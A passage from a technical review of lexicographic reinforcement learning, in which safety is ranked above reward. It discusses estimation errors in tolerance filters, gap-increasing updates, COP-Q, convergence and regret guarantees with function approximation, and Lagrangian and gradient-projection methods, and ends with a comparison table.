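With the original rewards, two of the runs at a constant rate ended in a policy that misses the 88% requirement. The falling rate removed the noise, but the agent still settled on the wrong policy every time, because on the return leg it ignores the risk it ran on the way out. The extra penalty supplies that information, and the falling rate then gives a perfect score in this task, but the same penalty failed in a variant with one more state.

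At the constant learning rate of 0.01, the estimated success of the direct route on the return leg fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.021, while its true value is only 0.02 above the threshold. Setting the threshold a tolerance below the best action's value would help little, because the gap between the indirect and direct routes is 0.10 and errors would have to stay below 0.025. Ding and colleagues expect these problems to be more common in deep agents, where the network adds further errors.

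Vamplew and colleagues tested the effect of overestimation alone in a version of the deep-sea treasure task with ten fixed options. They skipped learning, added errors to the true values and counted wrong choices over 1,000 trials. Adding the same amount to every value never changed which option a weighted sum selected. Under a fixed threshold on time, even a minimal amount caused many wrong choices, and larger amounts made almost every choice wrong. For example, with a threshold of −13, an option with a time value of −14 passes if its estimate is 2.5 too high.

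The first result does not apply to a tolerance measured from the best action's value, because a shift common to all actions cancels out of the comparison. The second test does apply, because each option received its own random error between 0 and δ. These errors did more damage than the common shift under every scoring rule tested. Two options' errors can differ by up to δ, so a tolerance filter needs a tolerance of at least δ and a gap of more than 2δ.

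### Reducing the error

Double Q-learning reduces overestimation, but this helps a tolerance filter only when the overestimation differs between actions, because the filter already ignores any amount that all actions share. Suppose one action leads to a state with two equally good choices and another to a state with ten, and each estimate is off by a random amount of up to 0.05. The maximum is too high by about 0.017 in the first state and 0.041 in the second. At a discount factor of 0.9, two equally safe actions then appear 0.022 apart, which uses up part of the tolerance. Double Q-learning can remove most of that difference.

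The dueling network in the Seaquest study has one branch for the value of the state and another for the differences between actions. An error in the first branch shifts all the estimates equally, so it does not change which actions pass the filter. By estimating the differences separately, the design targets the errors that do affect the filter. The dueling network outperformed a similar network without the split on 43 of 57 Atari games, but it does not stop churn. One of the two agents that Schaul and colleagues measured had a dueling network, and its top action still changed in about 6% of states per update.

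A learning rate that falls to zero worked well in the spaceship task because random outcomes caused all the noise there. In a network, it stops the fluctuations but also makes the remaining errors permanent. Acting on the target network instead of the current one keeps the filter stable for a while, but when Schaul and colleagues did this with Double DQN, scores fell in some games, apparently because churn had been helping the agent to explore.

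An ensemble averages the estimates of several trained networks. If their errors are independent, averaging four networks halves the standard deviation of the error, but it doesn't reduce errors they all share. Disagreement between the networks also roughly indicates e, so the agent could widen its tolerance in states where they disagree.

Many designs instead subtract a multiple of the disagreement from each estimate, to be cautious, but this can be counterproductive in a filter. If A and B are equally safe, but the networks disagree by 0.01 about A and by 0.05 about B, subtracting the full disagreement lowers B's estimate by 0.04 more than A's. With a tolerance of 0.03, the filter would then drop B. The designer may want this caution about unfamiliar actions, but has to allow for it when setting the tolerance.

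### Widening the gap

Gap-increasing updates lower the values of inferior actions and leave the best value unchanged. Advantage learning, for example, subtracts part of the current gap from the target:

target = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − c · [ max_b Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The weight c is between 0 and 1. With exact values, every gap ends up 1/(1 − c) times as large, according to *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022). At c = 0.9, C would appear 2.0 below the safest action instead of 0.20, and A and B would still tie.

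The same feedback also amplifies errors, so this is a less easy way to satisfy g > 4e than it looks. If every target for B is 0.01 too low, B falls 0.01 behind A, the update subtracts 0.9 of that gap, and this repeats until they are 0.10 apart. A persistent error therefore grows tenfold along with the gap, and the ratio between them does not improve. Noise that changes from one update to the next grows only about threefold at a small constant learning rate, so the ratio of gap to noise improves about threefold.

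Ties between actions are the weak point of gap-increasing updates. For their general family of these updates, Bellemare and colleagues guarantee that at least one of several equally good actions keeps its correct value. That is enough for an agent with a single reward, but an agent with ranked rewards needs all of them to keep their correct values. The guarantee also assumes that the values are represented exactly. *A Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that a fixed rule that widens the gaps between action values too far can prevent the agent from finding the best policy.

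Advantage learning has worked well with single rewards. When Bellemare and colleagues replaced only the update rule of a DQN with advantage learning, the agent did significantly better on 37 of 60 Atari games and worse on one. In Space Invaders, the gaps between action values were much larger, and the value estimates were lower and more realistic. Schaul and colleagues found that advantage learning substantially reduced churn.

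Another update from the 2015 paper can stop the agent from waiting forever. It calculates the value of an action that leads straight back to the same state as if the agent will keep repeating that action. In the earlier corridor, ten moves from the goal, waiting once lowers the value by only 0.03, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. Under this update, waiting has a value of 0, so the gap becomes 0.63 and the filter removes it. The same change would stop the agent in the maze from bumping into the wall next to the goal, while still permitting the detour.

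Bellemare and colleagues did not test ranked objectives, so this is a calculation, not an experimental result. The update also corrects only for actions that leave the agent in the same state. An agent could still go back and forth between two squares if a lower-ranked objective favoured it, and the update would rarely help a car with a camera, which almost never returns to exactly the same state.

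### Safety-first estimates in COP-Q

Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, build the ranking into the value estimates themselves. Their method is for robots with continuous actions, and it trains at least three networks that each estimate both safety and reward. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average estimates for safety and reward, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations across the networks, and ρ the correlation between them. The agent then uses

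safety = m₁ − β · u₁ · σ₁

reward = m₂ − β · σ₂ · [ u₁ · ρ + u₂ · √(1 − ρ²) ]

β sets the degree of caution, and u₁ and u₂ are the weights of the two objectives, scaled so that their squares add to 1. The safety estimate depends only on the uncertainty about safety, while the reward estimate also uses the correlation ρ. If the networks that give higher safety estimates tend to give lower reward estimates, ρ is negative and the method subtracts less from the reward. With equal weights, β = 1 and σ₂ = 1, it subtracts about 0.71 when ρ is 0 and 0.36 when ρ is −0.41, the average correlation for a simulated humanoid robot.

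The humanoid also showed the largest benefit. Over 1,000 test episodes, it fell 31 times on average, compared with between 912 and 970 times for three other ways of combining the estimates. A two-legged walker fell 13 times, compared with 19 to 88. The methods were about equal for a four-legged robot. The averages come from ten training runs per method.

COP-Q has no tolerance filter. In these walking tasks it maximises the sum of the two estimates, so a large enough reward can still outweigh safety. A lexicographic DQN could use the safety estimate for its first filter, but the falls in these tests are weak evidence of how well that would work, because the "safety" objective also included forward speed.

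Li and colleagues added speed because a signal that only records whether the robot is upright hardly ever changes. The networks' outputs are then nearly identical, and the method cannot estimate their correlation reliably. When they tried such a signal, COP-Q was no safer than separate estimates, and its training became unstable for two of the robots. The usual collision reward in lexicographic driving agents, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, is just as sparse.

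## What has been proved with function approximation

A lexicographic agent trains its first Q-function exactly as a single-reward agent would, and all later filters and targets depend on that function. The ranked method therefore cannot have a stronger guarantee than ordinary Q-learning with the same function approximation, which has only a weak guarantee even when the Q-values come from a linear function instead of a network.

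### Q-learning with a linear formula

In linear function approximation, the designer fixes a list of features φ(s, a) for each state and action in advance, and the agent computes Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of them. After each step, the agent changes each weight in proportion to its feature and to the error, which is the Q-learning target minus the current estimate.

This can fail even in a tiny task, such as a version of the earlier example with a single weight w, no rewards and two actions. From either state, "forward" leads to state 2 and "back" leads to state 1. The formula gives forward a value of w in state 1 and 2w in state 2, and gives back a value of 0 in both. With no rewards, all the true values are 0, so the correct w is again 0.

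If the discount factor is 0.9, w starts above 0 and the agent picks each action half the time, w still grows without limit. If the agent picked forward more than two-thirds of the time, w would shrink to 0.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that the weights converge with probability one if the agent follows a fixed policy that tries every action, and if, for some η > 0 and all weights w,

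M_learn ≥ 2(1 + η) · γ² · M_greedy(w)

M_learn is the average of the matrix φφᵀ over the states and actions that the agent visits. M_greedy(w) is the same average with the agent's actions replaced by those with the highest estimated values under w. With one weight, both are averages of a squared feature. In the example, M_learn is 1.25 and M_greedy(w) is 2.5, so the condition in the corrected version of the paper holds for discount factors below 0.5. However, w shrinks to 0 for any discount factor below 0.83, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

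A table is also a linear formula, with one feature per state and action that equals 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With n actions, these one-hot features meet the condition only for discount factors below 1/√(2n). This limit is 0.5 for two actions and 0.24 for the nine actions of Li and Czarnecki's car, although tabular Q-learning converges for every discount factor below 1. Melo and colleagues expect the condition to hold rarely in practice.

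For a lexicographic agent, the theorem covers only the first objective, and only if the agent does not act on its own filters while it learns. The same proof would work for the second objective if the safety filter were fixed, because a maximum over a fixed set of admissible actions behaves like an ordinary maximum. With a tabular agent, the filter eventually becomes fixed. With continuous states, an action usually lies arbitrarily close to the cut-off in some states, so the filter may keep changing in some states for as long as the agent trains.

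Melo and colleagues also prove that SARSA converges with linear features and finitely many states if the agent keeps exploring and its action probabilities change smoothly enough with the weights. A tolerance filter violates the smoothness requirement because an action's probability jumps when its estimate crosses the cut-off, however small the change in the weights.

A deep network is further from these results, because it learns its features as well as its weights.

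### What a lasting error costs the first objective

Even when the linear formula's estimates converge, they may be far from the true Q-values, because their limit solves the Bellman equation projected onto the values the formula can represent.

If every estimate for the first objective is within e of the true optimal value, an action that passes the first filter is at most τ + 2e below the best. By the earlier lemma on repeated losses, the agent then loses at most

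(τ + 2e)/(1 − γ)

on that objective. This holds for a lexicographic DQN too, but only if something guarantees the error e, which training does not. To keep tied actions together, the tolerance must also be at least 2e, so the bound is at least 4e/(1 − γ). For a safety objective with at most 1 at stake and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is informative only if e is below 0.0025.

Using the estimates more carefully would not help much. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) studies a single reward and episodes of H steps. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate loses an amount of order H · e, and the paper proves that no algorithm with only those estimates can improve on this by more than a constant factor. An algorithm that also collects data can reduce the loss by a factor of T, but the number of samples it needs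 grows exponentially with T.

The first proof uses a tree in which one of two actions earns e at every level and the other earns nothing. The action gap is no larger than the error, so the same estimates fit every possible arrangement of the good actions. A tolerance filter wide enough to cover the error would keep both actions at every level. If the second objective favoured the actions that earn nothing, the agent would lose the full H · e.

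### Linear transitions and rewards

Xue and colleagues avoid lasting errors by assuming that the transition probabilities and every objective's reward are linear functions of d known features. Every policy's Q-values are then linear in those features too, so the formula can represent them exactly. Episodes last H steps without discounting, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.

They measure performance by regret, which is the total value on an objective that the agent loses over K episodes compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. Their bound for objective i is, up to constants and logarithms,

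Λ_i · d · H² · √K, where Λ_i = 1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1)

λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict, and the designer has to supply it. Because the bound grows with √K, the average loss per episode falls towards zero. For the first objective, Λ₁ = 1, so λ does not affect the bound.

The constants in the proof are large. With ten features, ten steps and two objectives, the bound for the first objective exceeds the most the agent could lose until roughly ten trillion episodes have passed. The algorithm may learn much faster than that, but Xue and colleagues report no experiments.

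### A tolerance that shrinks with the uncertainty

The algorithm computes a width for each action, √(φᵀU⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector for the state and action, and U is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data collected so far at that step of the episode. With one-hot features, an action tried n times in a state has width 1/√(1 + n). The width multiplied by a factor β bounds the estimation error, and β grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

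1. Start with all actions and a level W of 1/2.
2. If every remaining action has a width of at most 1/√K, apply the filters with W = 1/√K and pick at random from what is left.
3. Otherwise, if some remaining action has a width above W, take that action to learn more about it.
4. Otherwise, apply the filters with the current W, halve W and return to step 2.

Suppose the agent has tried action A 15 times in a state and actions B and C 63 times each. The widths are 1/4 for A and 1/8 for B and C. At levels W = 1/2 and W = 1/4, no width is above W, so the agent only filters actions. If all three survive, it takes A at level W = 1/8 because A's width is above 1/8.

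The filter for objective i is the familiar one, with the tolerance

τ_i = (2 + 4λ + … + 4λ^(i−1)) · β · W

For the first objective, the tolerance is 2βW, twice the largest error. This is the smallest value in the range given earlier for a reliable filter. As the agent collects data, the tolerance falls towards zero but stays large enough to cover the errors. Skalse and colleagues conjectured that such a decaying tolerance would work in the tabular case, and the one-hot case applies the idea to episodes of fixed length.

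The larger tolerances for lower-priority objectives protect the lexicographically optimal action from being eliminated. In an example from Xue and colleagues, three actions have values of (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1), and the first is optimal. While the estimates are rough, the third action also passes the first filter, because 4 is close to 5. Without a larger tolerance on the second objective, the third action's value of 10 could then eliminate the first action.

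Here λ is 5, because the third action gains 5 on the second objective for a loss of 1 on the first. If βW is 0.25, the third action can still pass the first filter. The second tolerance is then 22 × 0.25 = 5.5, and the first action's estimate is at most 5 + 2 × 0.25 = 5.5 below the third's, so the first action passes the second filter. Once βW falls below 0.25, the first filter always removes the third action, so it can no longer rule out the first.

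### What the designer has to know instead of the gap

λ is assumed to be large enough that no action, compared with the optimal one, gains more than λ on objective i for each unit it loses on some higher-priority objective. In the earlier three-action state, C gains 4 units of speed over B and loses 0.20 in safety, so λ must be at least 20.

This is also the weight at which a weighted sum of safety and speed switches from C to B. The match is no coincidence. For two objectives, the assumption means that every action a satisfies

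λ · Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) ≤ λ · Q₁(a*) + Q₂(a*)

where a* is the optimal action. The lexicographically optimal policy therefore also maximises a weighted sum with weight λ. A designer who knows λ could use a somewhat larger weight, such as 2λ, and run any single-reward algorithm. A regret bound for that algorithm would then limit the loss on both objectives, with a similar dependence on λ. For two objectives, the assumption thus supplies the very knowledge whose absence was the main argument against weights.

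In a finite task, some λ always works for the true values, because H divided by the smallest nonzero action gap is large enough. But small gaps can require a large λ. If following another car too closely adds 0.01 to the risk and 5 to the speed value, λ must be at least 500. Then Λ₂ is at least 501 and Λ₃ is at least about 250,000. Since the average loss falls as 1/√K, bringing the bound for the second objective down to the same level as the first takes about 250,000 times as many episodes.

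Setting λ too high slows learning but does not change the final policy, because the tolerance shrinks anyway. In this respect λ is easier to choose than a fixed tolerance, which permits real losses forever if it is too large.

The proof uses a stronger form of the assumption than the definition of λ suggests, because it applies the assumption to values calculated from the agent's current estimates of future reward, which may be poor. Suppose the agent can stop for a reward of 0.5 or continue for no reward to a state where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The optimal policy is to continue. But while the agent still picks the worse action in the next state, stopping has the higher calculated value, so the assumption fails. This example has only one objective, so no choice of λ makes the assumption hold.

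### Two doubtful steps in the regret proof

The algorithm's targets use the next action the agent took when it collected the data, while the proof assumes the next action comes from the current policy. These differ whenever the policy has changed. Suppose an action leads to the three-action state, and the agent tried that action many times while it still picked A there. The stored speed targets are based on 2, although the agent would now pick B and get 5. If the low estimate has eliminated the action, the agent collects no new data to correct the estimate. Recomputing the next action for every stored transition, as LDQN does, would remove this mismatch.

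The other doubtful step, the derivation of the confidence width, is harder to repair. The width comes from an inequality that requires the noise to be unpredictable when the agent observes it, but the agent has fitted the next state's value to the same data. In the single-reward analysis by Jin and colleagues, handling this dependence adds a factor of √d to the bound. The usual method is to prove the inequality for a fine grid of value functions at once, which works for an ordinary maximum because similar weights give similar values. With a tolerance filter, a tiny change in the safety weights can make the speed value jump, so the usual grid is not enough. Xue and colleagues use neither a grid nor a substitute for one, and their bound lacks the extra √d.

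Neither problem arises in the last step of an episode, where there is no next value to estimate. The idea is therefore better supported in one-step tasks, known as bandits, which most of the earlier theory covers. Hüyük and Tekin studied ranked objectives for a finite list of actions in 2021, and Xue and co-authors later studied bandits with smooth and with linear rewards.

### When the linear model is wrong

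Real tasks are seldom exactly linear. If the linear model is off by at most ε_model in its rewards and transition probabilities, Xue and colleagues give a regret bound with an additional term of order

Λ_i · ε_model · d · H² · K

This term grows with the number of episodes, so the bound on the average loss no longer tends to zero. With an ε_model of 0.001, nine features and ten steps, the term adds about 0.9 per episode for the first objective, where the maximum loss is 10. For the second objective, a λ of 20 raises it to about 19, which is more than the maximum loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

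The tolerance also stops shrinking, and at the end of training the first objective's tolerance is still at least 4H · ε_model · (√d + 1), or 0.16 in this example. The printed rule multiplies part of this by β again, which seems to be a mistake, because the proofs add that part separately. The designer also has to know ε_model in advance to set the tolerance.

### Learning the weight with a Lagrangian

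Skalse and colleagues also prove convergence for a second family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly and use no action filter. The agent first maximises J₁ and records the level it reaches, k₁. It then maximises J₂ subject to J₁ ≥ k₁ − τ, and treats further objectives in the same way.

To handle the constraint, the agent uses a Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier μ ≥ 0:

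L₂(θ, μ) = J₂(θ) + μ · (J₁(θ) − k₁ + τ)

The policy moves to increase L₂. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while there is room to spare.

In the three-action state, let p be the probability of picking C instead of B. Safety is then −0.10 − 0.20p and speed is 5 + 4p, so L₂ changes by 4 − 0.20μ per unit of p. When μ is 0, the agent moves towards C and violates the constraint, so μ rises. Once μ passes 20, the agent moves back to B. The agent thus learns from experience the number that a weighted sum or the method of Xue and colleagues would need in advance.

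Running these stages one after another can be slow, so the algorithm runs them all at once at different speeds. The critics, which estimate values, learn fastest. The policy updates for the first objective are slower, those for the second are slower still, and the multiplier for the second stage changes slowest. Each learning rate must become negligible compared with the faster ones. Each part can then be analyzed as if the faster parts had already converged and the slower parts were fixed.

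For two objectives, suitable rates at step t would be t^(−0.6), t^(−0.7), t^(−0.8) and t^(−0.9). After a million steps, each is only about four times smaller than the one before, so the separation the proof relies on develops very slowly. The exponents must all lie between 0.5 and 1, so adding objectives brings the rates even closer together.

Here the tolerance τ instead ensures that some policy satisfies the safety constraint strictly, as the theory of Lagrangians requires. If k₁ is the best attainable safety, no policy can exceed it, so a positive τ is needed to lower the threshold below k₁. This tolerance must fall to zero faster than the policy's slowest learning rate, whereas the tolerance in a Q-learning filter must shrink more slowly than the errors. The difference arises because crossing the constraint changes a multiplier only slightly, while crossing a filter's cut-off adds or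 removes a whole action.

### Guarantees for lexicographic A2C and PPO

Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that if a policy-gradient algorithm reaches a local or global near-optimum with a single reward, its version for several ranked rewards reaches a local or global lexicographic near-optimum under the same conditions.

The proof relies on an inference that does not hold in general: if gradient ascent finds the optimum of each objective, it also finds the optimum of any weighted sum of them. The sum of two functions with one peak each can have two peaks if the original peaks are far enough apart, and gradient ascent may stop at the lower one. The repair is simple when all objectives share a discount factor. For a fixed multiplier μ, L₂ is then the return of the single reward R₂ + μR₁, plus a constant, so the single-reward guarantee applies directly.

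Two corollaries apply the theorem to standard algorithms. Lexicographic A2C, an actor-critic method for ranked objectives, converges to a local near-optimum if the states and actions are finite and each critic is linear in independent features. The result also requires that every state be reachable from every other under every policy. A collision that permanently ends the task breaks this condition, unless the designer treats the restart as part of the process.

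Lexicographic PPO, whose base algorithm limits how far the policy moves in one update, has a global convergence guarantee. The proof uses two-layer neural networks for the policy and the critics, and the remaining error tends to zero as the networks become infinitely wide, provided the penalty on large updates is strong enough. This is the closest of these results to deep learning, but it assumes that the critics' networks can represent the Q-values of every policy exactly. It also applies only to critics that evaluate the agent's current policy, so it does not cover the maximum in a DQN's target.

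"Near-optimum" means within an allowance ε_i for each objective. This allowance includes the critic's error and a term for how closely the policy network can imitate an arbitrary policy. For lower-priority objectives, the imitation term grows with the multipliers and with 1/(1 − γ). With a multiplier of 20, safety rewards of size 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, an imitation error of 0.001 adds about 2 to the allowance.

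The allowance on each objective also affects the guarantees for later ones. The guarantee for the third objective is relative only to policies that are near-optimal for the first two. An allowance on the first objective can therefore admit an action like Y in the earlier example, which scored −100 on the third.

In the GridNav test, where LDQN was safest but earned nothing, lexicographic A2C and PPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC. In CartSafe, by contrast, LDQN earned the most reward among the safer methods, while the two policy-gradient methods reduced cost more but earned less. The policy-gradient methods therefore did not consistently outperform LDQN, despite their stronger theory.

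### Projecting the gradient

A projection method needs no multipliers because it removes the part of each policy change that would harm a higher-priority objective. In the earlier example, this left the direction (0, 1), which is at right angles to the safety gradient (1, 0).

A direction at right angles to the safety gradient leaves safety unchanged only for infinitely small steps. Suppose safety is x − y² near the current parameters (0, 0). Its gradient is (1, 0), but a step of 0.1 in the direction (0, 1) lowers safety by 0.01. Tercan and Prabhu therefore project onto a cone around the safety gradient, which excludes directions almost at right angles to the gradient. With a margin Δ of 10 degrees, the projected direction is (0.14, 0.80), and a step of length 0.1 raises safety by about 0.008.

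If all objectives are smooth and concave and the steps are small enough, the algorithm provably improves the current objective without lowering the higher ones, until it reaches a point where no sufficiently cautious direction is left. A concave objective has no separate peaks or valleys. The expected return of a neural-network policy is rarely concave, so the proof supports the algorithm's design but does not cover its use in deep reinforcement learning.

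In a maze where the first objective is to avoid bad tiles and the second is to finish quickly, 7 of 10 runs found a policy with a 90% success rate. Tercan and Prabhu also used a benchmark in which the agent descends a binary tree of depth 5 to find a fruit with the right mix of six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning and projection without a cone both failed to find the desired fruit, but the cone method found it with a suitable Δ. These results are averages over only three runs.

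Qiu and colleagues project the lower objective's gradient onto the constraints from all higher objectives at once to find the closest allowed direction. They compute it with Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto one constraint at a time and corrects for earlier projections. This took 0.9 milliseconds with one goal, compared with 18 for the fastest general-purpose solver tested, but it was no longer faster with 100 goals.

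Their Theorem 1 states that the policy converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum if the learning rate for the policy is at most

2 · g_iᵀd / (L_i · ‖d‖²) for every objective i

Here g_i is the gradient of objective i, d is the chosen direction and L_i measures how sharply the objective curves. When two objectives conflict, the projection usually places d at right angles to the higher objective's gradient, as with the safety gradient (1, 0) and the direction (0, 1) in the example. Then g_iᵀd is 0, so the largest permitted learning rate is also 0. As stated, the theorem therefore does not cover steps where the projection matters. A cone would avoid this problem by keeping g_iᵀd above zero.

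A second theorem gives a lower bound on each objective's change per update. The bound includes a negative term proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, so it does not rule out a decrease in an objective.

The method randomly picks how many of the top objectives to include in each update, to keep the lower objectives from crowding out the higher ones. Tests suggest that this random choice matters. In a task with two goals behind an obstacle, the full method completed every objective, and swapping the order of the goals changed its route. Without the random choice, the agent earned more reward from the lower-ranked goal than from the higher-ranked one. In the same task, lexicographic PPO failed to avoid the obstacle, and Tercan and Prabhu's method did not get past the first goal.

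### The guarantees side by side

The table includes the tabular theorem for comparison. Skalse and colleagues present experiments with a lexicographic DQN but no convergence theorem for it, so its only entry in the table is the conditional bound derived above.

| Setting | Algorithm | Tolerance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite table | Lexicographic Q-learning, Skalse and colleagues | Above zero and below the action gap | Converges to a lexicographically optimal policy |
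| Linear transitions and rewards | Staged elimination, Xue and colleagues | Shrinks with the confidence width; the designer supplies λ | Average loss tends to zero, but two steps of the proof are doubtful |
| Linear model with error ε_model | The same | Cannot shrink below a level set by ε_model | Average loss may stay above zero; the proof has the same weaknesses |
| Finite states, linear critics | Lexicographic A2C, Skalse and colleagues | Falls to zero faster than the policy's learning rates | Local lexicographic near-optimum |
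| Very wide two-layer networks | Lexicographic PPO, Skalse and colleagues | The same | Global lexicographic near-optimum |
| Smooth, concave objectives | Cone projection, Tercan and Prabhu | None; uses fixed thresholds | Higher objectives do not fall while a lower one improves |
| Smooth objectives | Gradient projection, Qiu and colleagues | Zero by default | Local or global lexicographic optimum, but the permitted learning rate can be zero |
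| Deep network | Lexicographic DQN | Set by the designer | First objective loses at most (τ + 2e)/(1 − γ) if its error stays below e |
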